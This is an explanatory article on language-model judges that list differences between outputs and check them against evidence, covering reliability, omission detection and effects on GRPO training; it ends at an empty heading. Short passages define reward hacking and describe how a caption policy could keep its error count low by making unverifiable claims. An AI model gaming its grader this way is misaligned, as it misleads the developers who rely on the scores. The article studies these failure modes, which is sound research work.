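# Language models as judges that list differences and then check them: reliability, failure modes and effects on training

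## Grading by differences and the terms it needs

Difference-based grading uses one language model, called the *judge*, to grade another's output. The judge compares that output with a second output for the same task and lists the points on which the two disagree. It then checks each point against evidence, such as an image or a source document, and combines the results into a score. Developers use these scores to compare models and to train them.

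Suppose one caption for a photograph of a café describes four chairs under a red awning, and another describes three chairs under a green one. The judge writes down two disagreements, the number of chairs and the colour of the awning, and then looks at the photograph, which shows three chairs and a red awning. So the first caption is wrong about the chairs, and the second is wrong about the awning.

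*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training image-caption models, grades this way. Its examples of what captions can disagree about include awning colour and chair count. For each disagreement, its judge records the aspect, what each caption claims, and which claim the image supports (the first, the second, both or neither). Where a caption is wrong, the judge also records the type of error, a reason and a severity from 1 to 3.

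### What one score or one choice hides

The two usual ways of grading are simpler. One is the *whole-output score*, a single number for the entire output with no list of errors. The café captions might each get 7 out of 10, which wouldn't show that one has a counting error and the other a colour error. A rising score doesn't show what changed either. As *ClaimDiff-RL* points out, the captions may have become more accurate, less detailed, or merely more cautious. Showing the judge a second caption does not solve this by itself. In one of the comparison methods in *ClaimDiff-RL*, the judge sees a second caption but still returns only one number from 0 to 10 and a short sentence of rationale.

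Scores also tend to be coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different values, and it gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of same-prompt pairs. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the benchmark's quality labels across the whole dataset, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from prompts on which every answer was good or every answer was bad. Using the scores to pick the best of four answers would have captured 21% of the improvement that perfect picking offers over random picking.

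In the other common format, the judge picks the better of two outputs. When Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Where the scores had tied but the labels favoured one answer, the judge picked that answer 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could often tell the answers apart even when it had given them the same score on the 0–100 scale.

A judge that compares two responses usually picks a winner even when neither is better. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) built pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well. Judges that scored each response separately gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. Judges that compared the two declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, though the prompt allowed ties. Tone can decide such cases. In a second test, the researchers rewrote the losing response to be more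 assertive, wordier or more flattering, and about 35% of the pairwise picks flipped, compared with about 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran each comparison 50 times with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On average, 13.6% of the repeats went against the majority, while the judges' mean scores for the two responses differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10. These judges are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched responses, so the rates probably don't carry over to current judges.

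I think the size of the real gap between two answers explains why these findings seem to disagree on whether picking one works better than scoring each.

The picks on Landesberg's pairs were right 94.1% of the time where the labels showed a large gap and 66.3% where they showed a small one. Forcing a choice brings out real differences but also produces spurious ones when the items don't differ. The result is a single bit, so a preference for the first café caption would not show whether the chairs or the awning decided it.

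Difference-based grading keeps the list of differences behind a grade. The judge can still be wrong about a difference, but each difference is a small claim that a person can check against the photograph.

### The vocabulary

The *candidate output* is the output being graded, here the first caption. The *reference* is a second output, written by a person or a model, that the judge compares with the candidate. A reference can contain mistakes, such as the green awning, and a judge that treated it as an answer key would wrongly mark the red awning as an error. The *evidence* is the material that determines whether a claim is right. Here it is the photograph; for a summary it is the source document, and for a mathematical proof it is the problem statement.

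A *candidate difference* is a possible disagreement between the candidate output and the reference that the judge has listed but not yet checked. This includes omissions, such as when the reference mentions a chalkboard menu and the candidate output does not. The *verdict* is the judge's decision on one candidate difference after looking at the evidence.

Judges make two kinds of mistakes. A *false charge* is an error that the judge reports in a correct claim, as when it miscounts the chairs and marks "three" as wrong when there are three. A *missed error* is a real error or omission that the judge does not report. For example, if both captions put the café on a street corner when it stands mid-block, the captions agree, so the judge lists no candidate difference and misses the error.

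Two ratios measure these faults. *Precision* is the share of the reported errors that are real, and *recall* is the share of the real errors that the judge reports. If a caption contains five real errors and the judge reports four errors, three of them real, precision is 3/4 because one report is false, and recall is 3/5 because the judge missed two real errors. Neither ratio means much alone. For example, a judge that objected to every claim and every possible omission would have perfect recall.

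Examples of low recall are easy to find. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors, requires judges to mark the passages where the errors occur. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, marked 48% of the errors that people had found. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports low precision for judges that assigned specific error labels to models' output. Recall was generally higher, and average precision was close to zero for many labels. With labels such as "missing detail", the judges caught a fair share of the real omissions but also reported many that were not there. Neither benchmark tests difference-based grading, so these results don't predict how well it works.

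In error detection, a "false positive" usually means a reported error that isn't there. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grader errors in reinforcement learning, uses the term for nearly the opposite, an incorrect response that earns a reward. For a judge that passes or fails a whole response, *false acceptance* (passing a wrong response) and *false rejection* (failing a right one) are clearer terms.

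### From a score to a trained model

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the *policy*, to produce outputs that earn a higher numerical *reward*. When a judge does the grading, its score becomes the reward, and that score can come from any of the formats above. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a study of training for long-form writing, includes a setup in which the judge gives each response a score from 0 to 10. In another of its setups, the reward is the share of comparisons that a response wins against other responses to the same query.

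A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses an average instead. For each prompt the policy writes a group of *G* outputs, the judge scores them, and each output *i* with reward *r<sub>i</sub>* receives an *advantage*:

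$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the policy keep the changes moderate. If four captions of the café receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The policy becomes more likely to write the first caption and less likely to write the last, and the middle two have no effect. *DeepSeekMath* draws 64 outputs per question and *ClaimDiff-RL* draws 8 captions per image. Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, and a variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

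The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how an output compares with others for the same prompt. A judge that takes 0.2 off every caption of a photograph therefore does no harm, because the mean also falls by 0.2, but one that misreads the awning in only some captions changes which of them the policy learns from. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The ties that Landesberg counted therefore seem likely to hurt training too, although Landesberg measured only selection.

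The formula also limits what itemised grading can deliver, because the standard version gives every token of an output the same advantage. If a caption is right about the awning and wrong about the chairs, training makes both descriptions more likely or both less likely. The list of verdicts gives the score a better basis, but the verdicts are still combined into one number before the policy is updated.

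GRPO cannot detect when the judge is wrong. Gupta and Joshi note that it amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including mistakes. *Reward hacking* is when a policy raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the judge instead of doing the task better.

### Where the design came from

Proposing differences with one model and testing them with another began as a way to explore data. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) wanted a short description of how two large sets of texts differ, such as opinions on Twitter from last year and this year. GPT-3 proposed the differences. Only a few texts fit into its prompt, so it generated each proposal from five texts in each set. A second model, UnifiedQA, then tested each of 60 proposals on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each set. The system ranked the proposals by how well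 they separated the two sets and kept the top five.

The tester improved the results substantially. The researchers ran the system on 54 datasets for which people had already written descriptions. With a smaller GPT-3 as the proposer, no special training and no tester, it came close to the human description on 4 of them. Adding the tester raised this to 17, training the proposer for the job raised it to 33, and using a larger GPT-3 raised it to 41.

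A year later, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also gave the proposer a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs using patients' own reports. GPT-3 again produced 60 hypotheses, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia". Another model, Flan-T5, judged whether each hypothesis held for individual reports, and the system discarded hypotheses that failed a t-test with a significance threshold of 0.001. The paper also presents a method for training better proposers, based on the principle that validating a discovery is easier than generating one.

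Difference-based grading relies on a similar assumption under harder conditions. A hypothesis about thousands of patient reports is tested many times, so a few wrong answers from the tester have little effect on the average. But the judge checks the chair count in the café only once, against one photograph, and no later step corrects a miscount.

The original use also continues. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two models by having a language model list the differences between their responses to 1,000 prompts. Recurring differences are merged into hypotheses, which a judge tests on 500 new prompts. One test model had a planted habit of assuming that the user was a woman. The habit hardly showed in the responses, so the method never proposed it and the judge never tested for it. Because the checking step only rejects bad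 proposals, it cannot recover a difference that the listing step missed.

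## Finding the candidate differences

The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* receives an image, the candidate caption and a reference caption. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the reference captions and also acts as the judge. A single prompt covers both listing the differences and checking them, and the judge returns all its findings in one reply. Starting with the differences between the captions narrows the search. Countless true statements could be made about a photograph, and a 200-word caption makes dozens of claims, but two captions of the same photograph usually disagree at far fewer points.

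Suppose the café photograph also shows a chalkboard menu, which only the reference mentions. The judge's records might then look like this:

| Field | Difference 1 | Difference 2 | Difference 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect | chair count | awning colour | chalkboard menu |
| Candidate's claim | four chairs | red awning | nothing |
| Reference's claim | three chairs | green awning | a menu by the door |
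| Which side the image supports | reference | candidate | reference |
| Candidate's error | count mismatch, severity 3 | none | detail omission, severity 2 |
| Reference's error | none | colour hallucination, severity 3 | none |

The aspect is free text, so the judge can report any kind of difference it finds. An earlier method, SC-Captioner, parsed captions into fixed sets of objects, attributes and relations. *ClaimDiff-RL* argues that a fixed scheme can miss lettering, style, lighting and layout. The error type is also free text, though the prompt calls for specific labels and discourages using "hallucination" or "omission" alone. The same mistake can therefore appear as "count mismatch" in one record and "wrong number" in another, which makes errors harder to tally by type.

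Severity depends mostly on the kind of error. False statements, wrong counts and wrong identities get a 3, missing or incomplete secondary details get a 2, and lapses of style or tone get a 1. Miscounting a flock of distant birds would therefore be rated more severe than omitting a menu, even if the menu matters more to the reader. The guidelines have no level for leaving out something central. The prompt also asks for an overall winner, which the reward formulas ignore.

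Because the listing and the checking happen in the same reply, nobody can see which differences the judge noticed and then left out.

### Contradictions, extra information and missing facts

The record has no field for the kind of difference between the two captions. *ClaimDiff-RL* uses a separate prompt to classify differences, which the researchers used to evaluate their trained models on 160 images with human-written captions. The prompt defines three kinds. In a *contradiction*, the candidate and the reference make incompatible claims, such as four chairs and three chairs. *Extra information* appears only in the candidate, and a *missing fact* appears only in the reference.

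For contradictions and extra information, the judge looks at the image and marks the candidate's claim as verified, false or ambiguous. Only false claims count as hallucinations. A caption therefore isn't penalized for mentioning a bicycle that is in the image but was overlooked by the human writer.

Missing facts get no such check. If the human caption mentions a chalkboard menu and the candidate doesn't, this counts as an omission even if the human writer imagined the menu. The reward prompt, as written, is stricter because it tells the judge to say which caption the image supports for each difference. The number of missing facts also has no natural limit, since no caption can mention everything in a photograph. The count therefore depends on how much detail the human caption contains.

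### What the reference adds to the search

*ClaimDiff-RL* tests how much the reference helps. The researchers had the same judge look for errors in the captions that one of their trained models wrote for the 160 images, once with the human caption and once without.

| | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per caption | 1.52 | 0.97 |
| Missing facts per caption | 0.80 | 0.44 |
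| Captions with at least one hallucination | 111 | 77 |

The captions were identical in both runs, so the counts were lower only because the judge found fewer differences. A model graded without references would therefore look more accurate than an equally good one graded with them. The same problem could arise in a milder form if one set of references is terse and another is detailed.

The reference probably explains only part of the gap. Without it, the judge is prompted to split the caption into claims and check each one, then write a "concise checklist" of important facts and see which of them the caption covers, without penalising missing background details. With the reference, any fact from the human caption can count as missing, important or not. That difference alone would lower the second count. The fall in reported hallucinations is harder to attribute to the prompts. Without a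 reference, the judge was instructed to check every claim in the caption, which in principle covers every false claim that a comparison could reveal, but it still reported a third fewer.

It is also unclear how many of the additional findings are real, because *ClaimDiff-RL* doesn't report how many in each run a person would confirm. Gemini and GPT-5.2 agreed somewhat better on the counts when both had the reference, which is evidence that the counts aren't pure noise. But a reference can lead two judges to the same wrong conclusion. If it mentions three chairs and a fourth is half hidden behind a table, both judges may mark a correct "four" as an error.

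### Errors that create no difference

The true number of errors could also be higher than either count, because some errors never show up in a comparison. The table below lists the combinations for a single detail of the photograph.

| | Reference is right | Reference is wrong | Reference doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is right** | no difference, and none needed | contradiction | extra information |
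| **Candidate is wrong** | contradiction | no difference if both make the same mistake | extra information |
| **Candidate doesn't mention it** | missing fact | apparent missing fact | no difference |

Listing the differences between two captions misses any fault they share. Both captions may make the same mistake, as the two café captions did with the street corner. They may also omit the same thing, such as the cyclist in the foreground. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that the judge may be less likely to evaluate an aspect that the reference omits. It adds that a reference full of odd details can draw the judge's attention to things that hardly matter.

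Shared mistakes are more likely in this set-up than between two independent writers. Before reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write long captions from examples that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had produced for two million images. The same model then wrote the references and judged the differences. If Gemini tends to misread a certain style of shop sign, the policy may have learned the same error, the reference may repeat it, and the judge may not flag it. *ClaimDiff-RL* doesn't measure how often this happens. A reference from a different model or a person would remove part of the overlap, as the human captions do in the 160-image evaluation.

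A later check can't fill these gaps. One example was the planted habit that Kempf and colleagues' listing model never proposed. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) found the same limit in a fact-checking system. The system copies out document passages that answer who, what, when, where, why and how about a claim, and reaches a verdict from them. A rule-based verifier can then keep the verdict, withdraw a finding that the evidence supports the claim, or restore one that the earlier step had refused.

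On all four datasets, adding the verifier reduced one type of error, in which the system combined passages about different events. Errors about the wrong person or event, or about the wrong property of the right one, persisted. In those cases, the passage needed to correct the error was never copied out. So even a verifier that can overturn verdicts in both directions is limited by the passages the earlier step copies out.

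In difference-based grading, the list of candidate differences limits recall. If the list contains 70% of a caption's real errors and the check confirms 90% of those, the grade reflects 63% of the errors. A perfect check would raise that only to 70%.

### Why omissions are hard to list

Missing facts are a special problem for the listing step because an omission leaves no words in the candidate output to examine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this problem in nearly its simplest form. Models received poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes, each alongside a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, and had to list the deleted lines. A judge looking for missing facts has a similar task, with the reference as the original, but real outputs also paraphrase.

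The benchmark has 4,302 such tasks, with an average input of about 5,000 tokens. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, so a model can't do well by copying the whole original. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the highest average of the 14 models, at 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning reached 69.6%, GPT-4o 42.0% and Mixtral-8x7B 14.7%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

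The same kind of model finds added text easily. Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and the code changes, at the same rate as the deletions, and asked three models to find the added lines. All three scored close to 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code.

The researchers attribute this to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer, the architecture behind these models, draws on information from other positions in the text. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no positions for the model to attend to. To test this explanation, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

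That result fits the attention hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help any reader. Markers aren't a usable fix for grading, since placing them requires knowing what is missing.

Models did worse at identifying missing lines when fewer were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that long runs of deleted lines are easier to reproduce than scattered single ones. A strong caption with one important omission may therefore be harder to judge than a poor caption with twenty.

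All 14 models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would do on the same task. Reasoning improved the results by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 additional tokens, but newer models reason better and at greater length. A short program could also solve these tasks by comparing lines. It matters more whether judges notice missing content when there are no matching lines to compare, and the best evidence on that is more recent.

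### Missing facts in clinical notes

AI scribes draft medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge can then check the note against the transcript for errors. In three published audits by people, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether judges catch such omissions.

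The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a complete note and a copy with one planted error. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in 202. They couldn't use clinicians' own notes as the standard, because all 98 they audited had material discrepancies with their transcripts. Instead, models extracted a fact sheet from each transcript, other models audited it, and the researchers repaired the notes to match the fact sheet.

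They then compared eight judge designs. Some judges checked only that the transcript supported the note, while others also checked that nothing important was missing. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and did this either once or eight times. When the flawed note contained added or altered facts, it scored below the complete version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flaw was an omission, the range was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

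Without the twin to compare against, the judges could barely distinguish notes with an omission from complete ones. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones. Two of the yes/no designs flagged over 40% of notes with an omission, but also almost a third of complete ones.

Telling the judge more clearly to look for omissions helped only a little. One judge, already in commercial use, had an instruction that omissions were not errors. With that instruction, it flagged 16.4% of notes that had an omission, compared with 13.1% without it and 25.6% with an instruction to report omissions instead. The judge flagged 12.1% of complete notes under all three wordings. Fox and colleagues also used a program to rewrite two of the judges' prompts, but the gains disappeared on held-out notes.

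Asking for more reports also produces more wrong ones. In a companion audit of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, a verification panel upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and 24.6% of the suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap to how objectively each kind of claim can be checked. A checker can settle a suspected wrong dose by comparing two numbers, but to reject a suspected omission, the checker has to find the fact somewhere in the note, possibly in different words. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, about a quarter were rejected because the note stated the fact elsewhere.

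The human audits show that omissions are not rare, despite the low survival rate. Some rejections could also have been wrong, since a strict panel would reject real omissions too. There is a little evidence that this panel was not too strict. A physician who co-wrote the study reviewed ten rejected findings of various kinds, could judge eight of them, and would have restored none.

### Listing what should be there

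Replacing the open question of whether anything is missing with a series of closed questions did help. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline in which one model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that a note should contain, about 39 per consultation. A second step drops weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. The judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

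Their other successful method does much the same within one call. Its prompt, which came from an early run of the automatic rewriting program, tells the judge to list the facts first and check them afterwards. The method performed poorly at first because the researchers allowed the judge no reasoning and only a short answer. Once the judge had room to follow the instructions, the method became the best detector in the study.

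| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best 0–10 score for the whole note | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best yes/no verdict, eight votes | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Pipeline with a separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and then checks, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method misses almost two thirds of the notes with an omission, and it gives no reason for its flags. The pipeline names the missing fact, which makes a flag much quicker to check, but it costs about ten times as much per note.

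The list accounts for roughly a third of the improvement, and having to answer about each item accounts for the rest. When the researchers put the pipeline's fact list into an ordinary judge's prompt but still asked for one score, the share of correctly ordered omission pairs rose from 57.0% to 63.4%. Asking for a separate verdict on each item of a similar list raised it to 78.6%. With more reasoning, the ordinary judge reached 67.0% without the list and 69.9% with it. Averaging the separate verdicts loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average.

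The pipeline and the researchers' test both start by extracting facts from the transcript, so the test may favor the pipeline. Fox and colleagues reply that a cruder method, which used different prompts and a different model for the extraction, ordered the pairs about as well. They also gave the physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which judgment came from which. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten, but this is modest support because the sample was small and the physician was an author.

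How much the pipeline helps also depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, an ordinary scored judge already flagged 16.5% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of complete notes. The pipeline flagged 22.1% of notes with an omission at the same false-positive rate. This newer model missed fewer omissions, but it still detected additions and alterations far more easily.

Neither method reliably detects when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this type, and the single prompt flagged four. These misses are partly defensible, since a careful reader could still find the fact. In most of these notes, though, the fact appeared under a different heading from the one where a clinician would look.

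The planted errors also stood out more than real ones. On 261 real notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of those with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of those in which the panel had found none. Real notes omit more facts overall, so a threshold set on the test pairs doesn't transfer to them.

A reference helps difference-based grading in roughly the way the fact list helps here. It gives the judge specific things to look for in the candidate output, so the judge can check whether the menu is there instead of asking what might be missing. But a reference lists only what its writer chose to include. A list drawn directly from the evidence doesn't have that limit, but it needs to be long enough. In the clinical study, using a checklist of about 25 items put 64.7% of the omission pairs in the correct order, while using the cruder method's list of about 62 facts did so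 for 81.7%. The request for a "concise" checklist may therefore be one reason the judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* found so few missing facts without a reference.

However, a fact list drawn from the evidence doesn't help find invented content, because a fabricated symptom doesn't remove anything from the list. The pipeline's coverage score ranked the flawed note below its twin in only 66% of pairs with an added or altered fact, worse than all eight ordinary designs. A judge has to look in the candidate for what the evidence or reference contains, and then check what the candidate has added.

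### Errors in splitting text into claims

All these methods depend on cutting text into pieces small enough to check. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the judge does this when it decides what counts as one difference. "Four chairs under a red awning" versus "three chairs under a green awning" could be one difference or two. If the judge treats it as one, its instructions are to name only the dominant error, so the other is not counted. Other graders split the output into separate claims first, which makes the quality of the split easier to study.

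Current models seem to split text quite faithfully. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to break answers to veterinary questions into claims. The researchers checked 120 passages by hand and found problems in 11 (9%). In five the meaning had shifted slightly, in three the split was incomplete, in two a word such as "it" no longer referred to anything, and one contained uninformative claims. None of the splits contained invented content, and the problems had only a small effect on the final scores. The model could see up to 2,000 characters of preceding text, which probably helped. *VETSCORE* didn't try to detect omissions, and a fact missing from an answer never becomes a claim.

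Splitting can also make errors easier to find. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) looked for unreliable statements by testing whether a model repeats them when it answers the same question again. Scoring individual claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences.

Even a faithful split of a claim can change the verdict. Dey and Collomosse compared direct fact-checking with a version that forced each claim into the slots who, what, when, where, why and how. On FEVER, a dataset of short factual claims, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. A slot judged on its own loses the context of the full claim, so a passage can contain the right person and the right date but describe a different event. Having the model reread the evidence against the whole claim raised accuracy to 78.7%.

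The rigid slots caused most of the drop in performance. When Dey and Collomosse let the model split each claim into as many single facts as it contained, Gemma reached 93.3% on FEVER, better than with no splitting. But on a dataset of more complex claims, the smaller Qwen3 4B scored about five points lower with this splitting than with direct checking.

The best number of facts to include in a claim also depends on the model that checks it. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that one of their verifiers, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, was most confident with two facts at a time, although the usual practice is to split claims down to one. They trained a small program to decide when to stop splitting for a given verifier, and it raised accuracy by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 across their tests. The verifiers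 had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger judges may be less sensitive to the number of facts.

The number of pieces also matters because a verifier's mistakes accumulate. Lu and colleagues count a claim as true only if all its parts pass. If a verifier is right about each true part 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it accepts a true claim with four parts only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. A judge that counts errors has a similar problem, because each additional piece is another chance to report an error that isn't there.

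These findings are compatible because Kartáč and colleagues checked whether the pieces kept the original text's meaning, while the other two groups measured whether a verifier judged the pieces correctly. *ClaimDiff-RL* is probably less likely to lose context than systems that check each piece alone, since its judge has both full captions and the image when it decides. But its error count can still depend on the size of the pieces. Two judges that find the same faults in the café caption can report different numbers of errors because one lists the chairs and the awning separately.

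## Checking each difference against the evidence

After listing a candidate difference, the judge has to decide which side the evidence supports. The training prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* allows four verdicts:

| Verdict | Café example | Who has an error |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate right | "red awning" against "green awning"; the awning is red | reference |
| Reference right | "four chairs" against "three chairs"; there are three | candidate |
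| Both wrong | "a menu in French" against "a menu in Italian"; the menu is in Spanish | both |
| Both supported | "a chalkboard by the door" against "a menu by the door"; the chalkboard is the menu | neither |

If the judge could only name a winner, it would have to credit one of the two wrong descriptions of the menu. The judge can answer "both supported" when a difference turns out to be a matter of wording, or when it should not have listed the difference at all. It needs this option because the prompt asks for "one or more" differences, which could lead it to list one even when the captions agree.

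The judge records its verdict and the candidate's errors in separate fields, and only the errors affect the reward. The prompt doesn't require the two to match. For example, the judge could decide that the photograph supports the candidate's description of the awning and still record an error because the description is too vague. Auditors of such a judge should therefore read the recorded errors as well as the verdicts.

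### When the photograph doesn't settle the question

None of the four verdicts fits a difference that the evidence can't settle. Suppose a shape behind a table could be a fourth chair or a coat stand. Under the prompt's rule for hedged captions, "possibly four chairs" is an error if the photograph clearly shows three, but not if the photograph is ambiguous. The prompt has no rule for when one caption states "four", the other states "three", and the photograph doesn't show which is right. The judge must then mark one caption right and the other wrong, mark both wrong or mark both right.

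When the judge can't determine which caption is right, accepting both lets the policy guess confidently without penalty, while faulting both penalises a caption that may be right. If the judge tends to favour the reference in these cases, the policy learns to guess what the reference contains.

The evaluation prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* has an "ambiguous" label for such cases and instructs the judge to choose it when uncertain. Claims with this label don't count as hallucinations, and *ClaimDiff-RL* describes the resulting count as conservative.

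Counting only rejected claims avoids penalizing a caption for claims the judge can't decide on, but it can make captions that are hard to check look more accurate than they are. For example, two captions might each make 20 claims that the human caption lacks. The judge verifies 18 of the first caption's claims and rejects 2. It verifies 8 of the second's, rejects 2 and can't decide on 10. Both captions get a count of 2, although the second could contain anywhere from 2 to 12 false claims. A model could keep its count low by describing things that no photograph can confirm, such as how long a customer has been waiting.

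When a judge labels a contradiction ambiguous, it can leave a real error out of the count. If one caption mentions three chairs and the other mentions four, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose the judge labels ten such contradictions ambiguous and the candidate caption is wrong in half of them. The hallucination count then omits five errors. Two equally accurate judges would also report different hallucination rates if one of them used the label more readily. Reporting ambiguous claims as a third number, next to hallucinations and missing facts, would show how many of these cases there are. This would require no extra judging, since the judge already labels them.

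### A stronger judge doesn't replace the evidence

A judge can check a claim only against evidence it receives. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. The question was how much homeowners typically pay to build an extra storey. A system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain the information. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it was also shown the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

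In the study, the company Hosho ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, with and without the source. In one test, the judges decided whether each of 1,100 claims from the LLM-AggreFact collection was supported by a document. In the other, they looked for errors that people had marked in 250 answers from RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied material, and also read 50 answers without errors. The ranges below run from the lowest result among the three judges to the highest.

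| | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| F1 on RAGTruth | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| Text wrongly flagged in error-free answers | 73–80% | 25–57% |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of bad claims that the judge flags and the share of good claims that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5.

The source helps, as expected, because nobody can tell from a claim alone whether a particular document supports it. Without the source, a better judge helped little. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet no judge without the source did as well as the worst judge with it. Once the judges could see the source, strength did matter on RAGTruth, where their F1 scores ranged from 0.336 to 0.476. So a developer should give the judge the right evidence before paying for a stronger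 one.

Before running the study's experiments, the researchers wrote down 83 testable predictions, and they tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the criteria set for them, though the results went in the predicted direction for 50. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm that they were written before the experiments. Many of the failures were numerical predictions drawn from a theory of control systems. The contrast between judges with and without the source was much better supported. The results in the table rely on the datasets' own labels and scoring method.

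### More suspicion without evidence

A judge without the source can flag correct sentences as errors. On news summaries from the FRANK dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. When it could see the source article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, though it also caught slightly fewer of the real errors (84%). Adding a reference summary alongside the article undid most of the reduction in false flags.

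The wrong source can be worse than none. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge passages that belonged to a different RAGTruth question but had about the same length:

| What the judge saw besides the answer | Marked errors found | False charges per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| Passages for another question | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The right passages | 92.3% | 7.5 |

When given the wrong passages, the judge flagged more of the text, and some of the extra flags happened to mark real errors. This would look like an improvement if recall were the only measure.

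The middle column is less reliable than the right-hand one. A small language model decided whether each complaint referred to a marked error, and the results depend heavily on how strict that matching is. In a larger run, a stricter method gave credit for any complaint that quoted the marked words. Under this method, the judge found 95% of the errors without the source and 92% with it, because its quotes covered nearly all of the text.

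Giving the judge the source helps it find some kinds of error but makes it miss more of others. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 error categories by where the evidence for the error lies. The source raised recall by 0.21 on average when all the evidence lay outside the output, but lowered it by 0.10 when all the evidence lay in the output itself, as with a grammatical mistake. The losses came mainly from translations out of English, where the researchers suspect that the source distracted the judge from the wording. For summaries of long documents, the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge couldn't use the evidence in a source that long.

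All of these tests used text. A caption judge always receives the photograph but may misread it. *ClaimDiff-RL* lists small objects, hard-to-read lettering and subjective descriptions of style among the likely sources of wrong verdicts. If a judge can't make out the chairs in a dark corner, it may become more likely to reject claims, much like a judge without a photograph, but nobody has shown this.

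### How much evidence the judge needs

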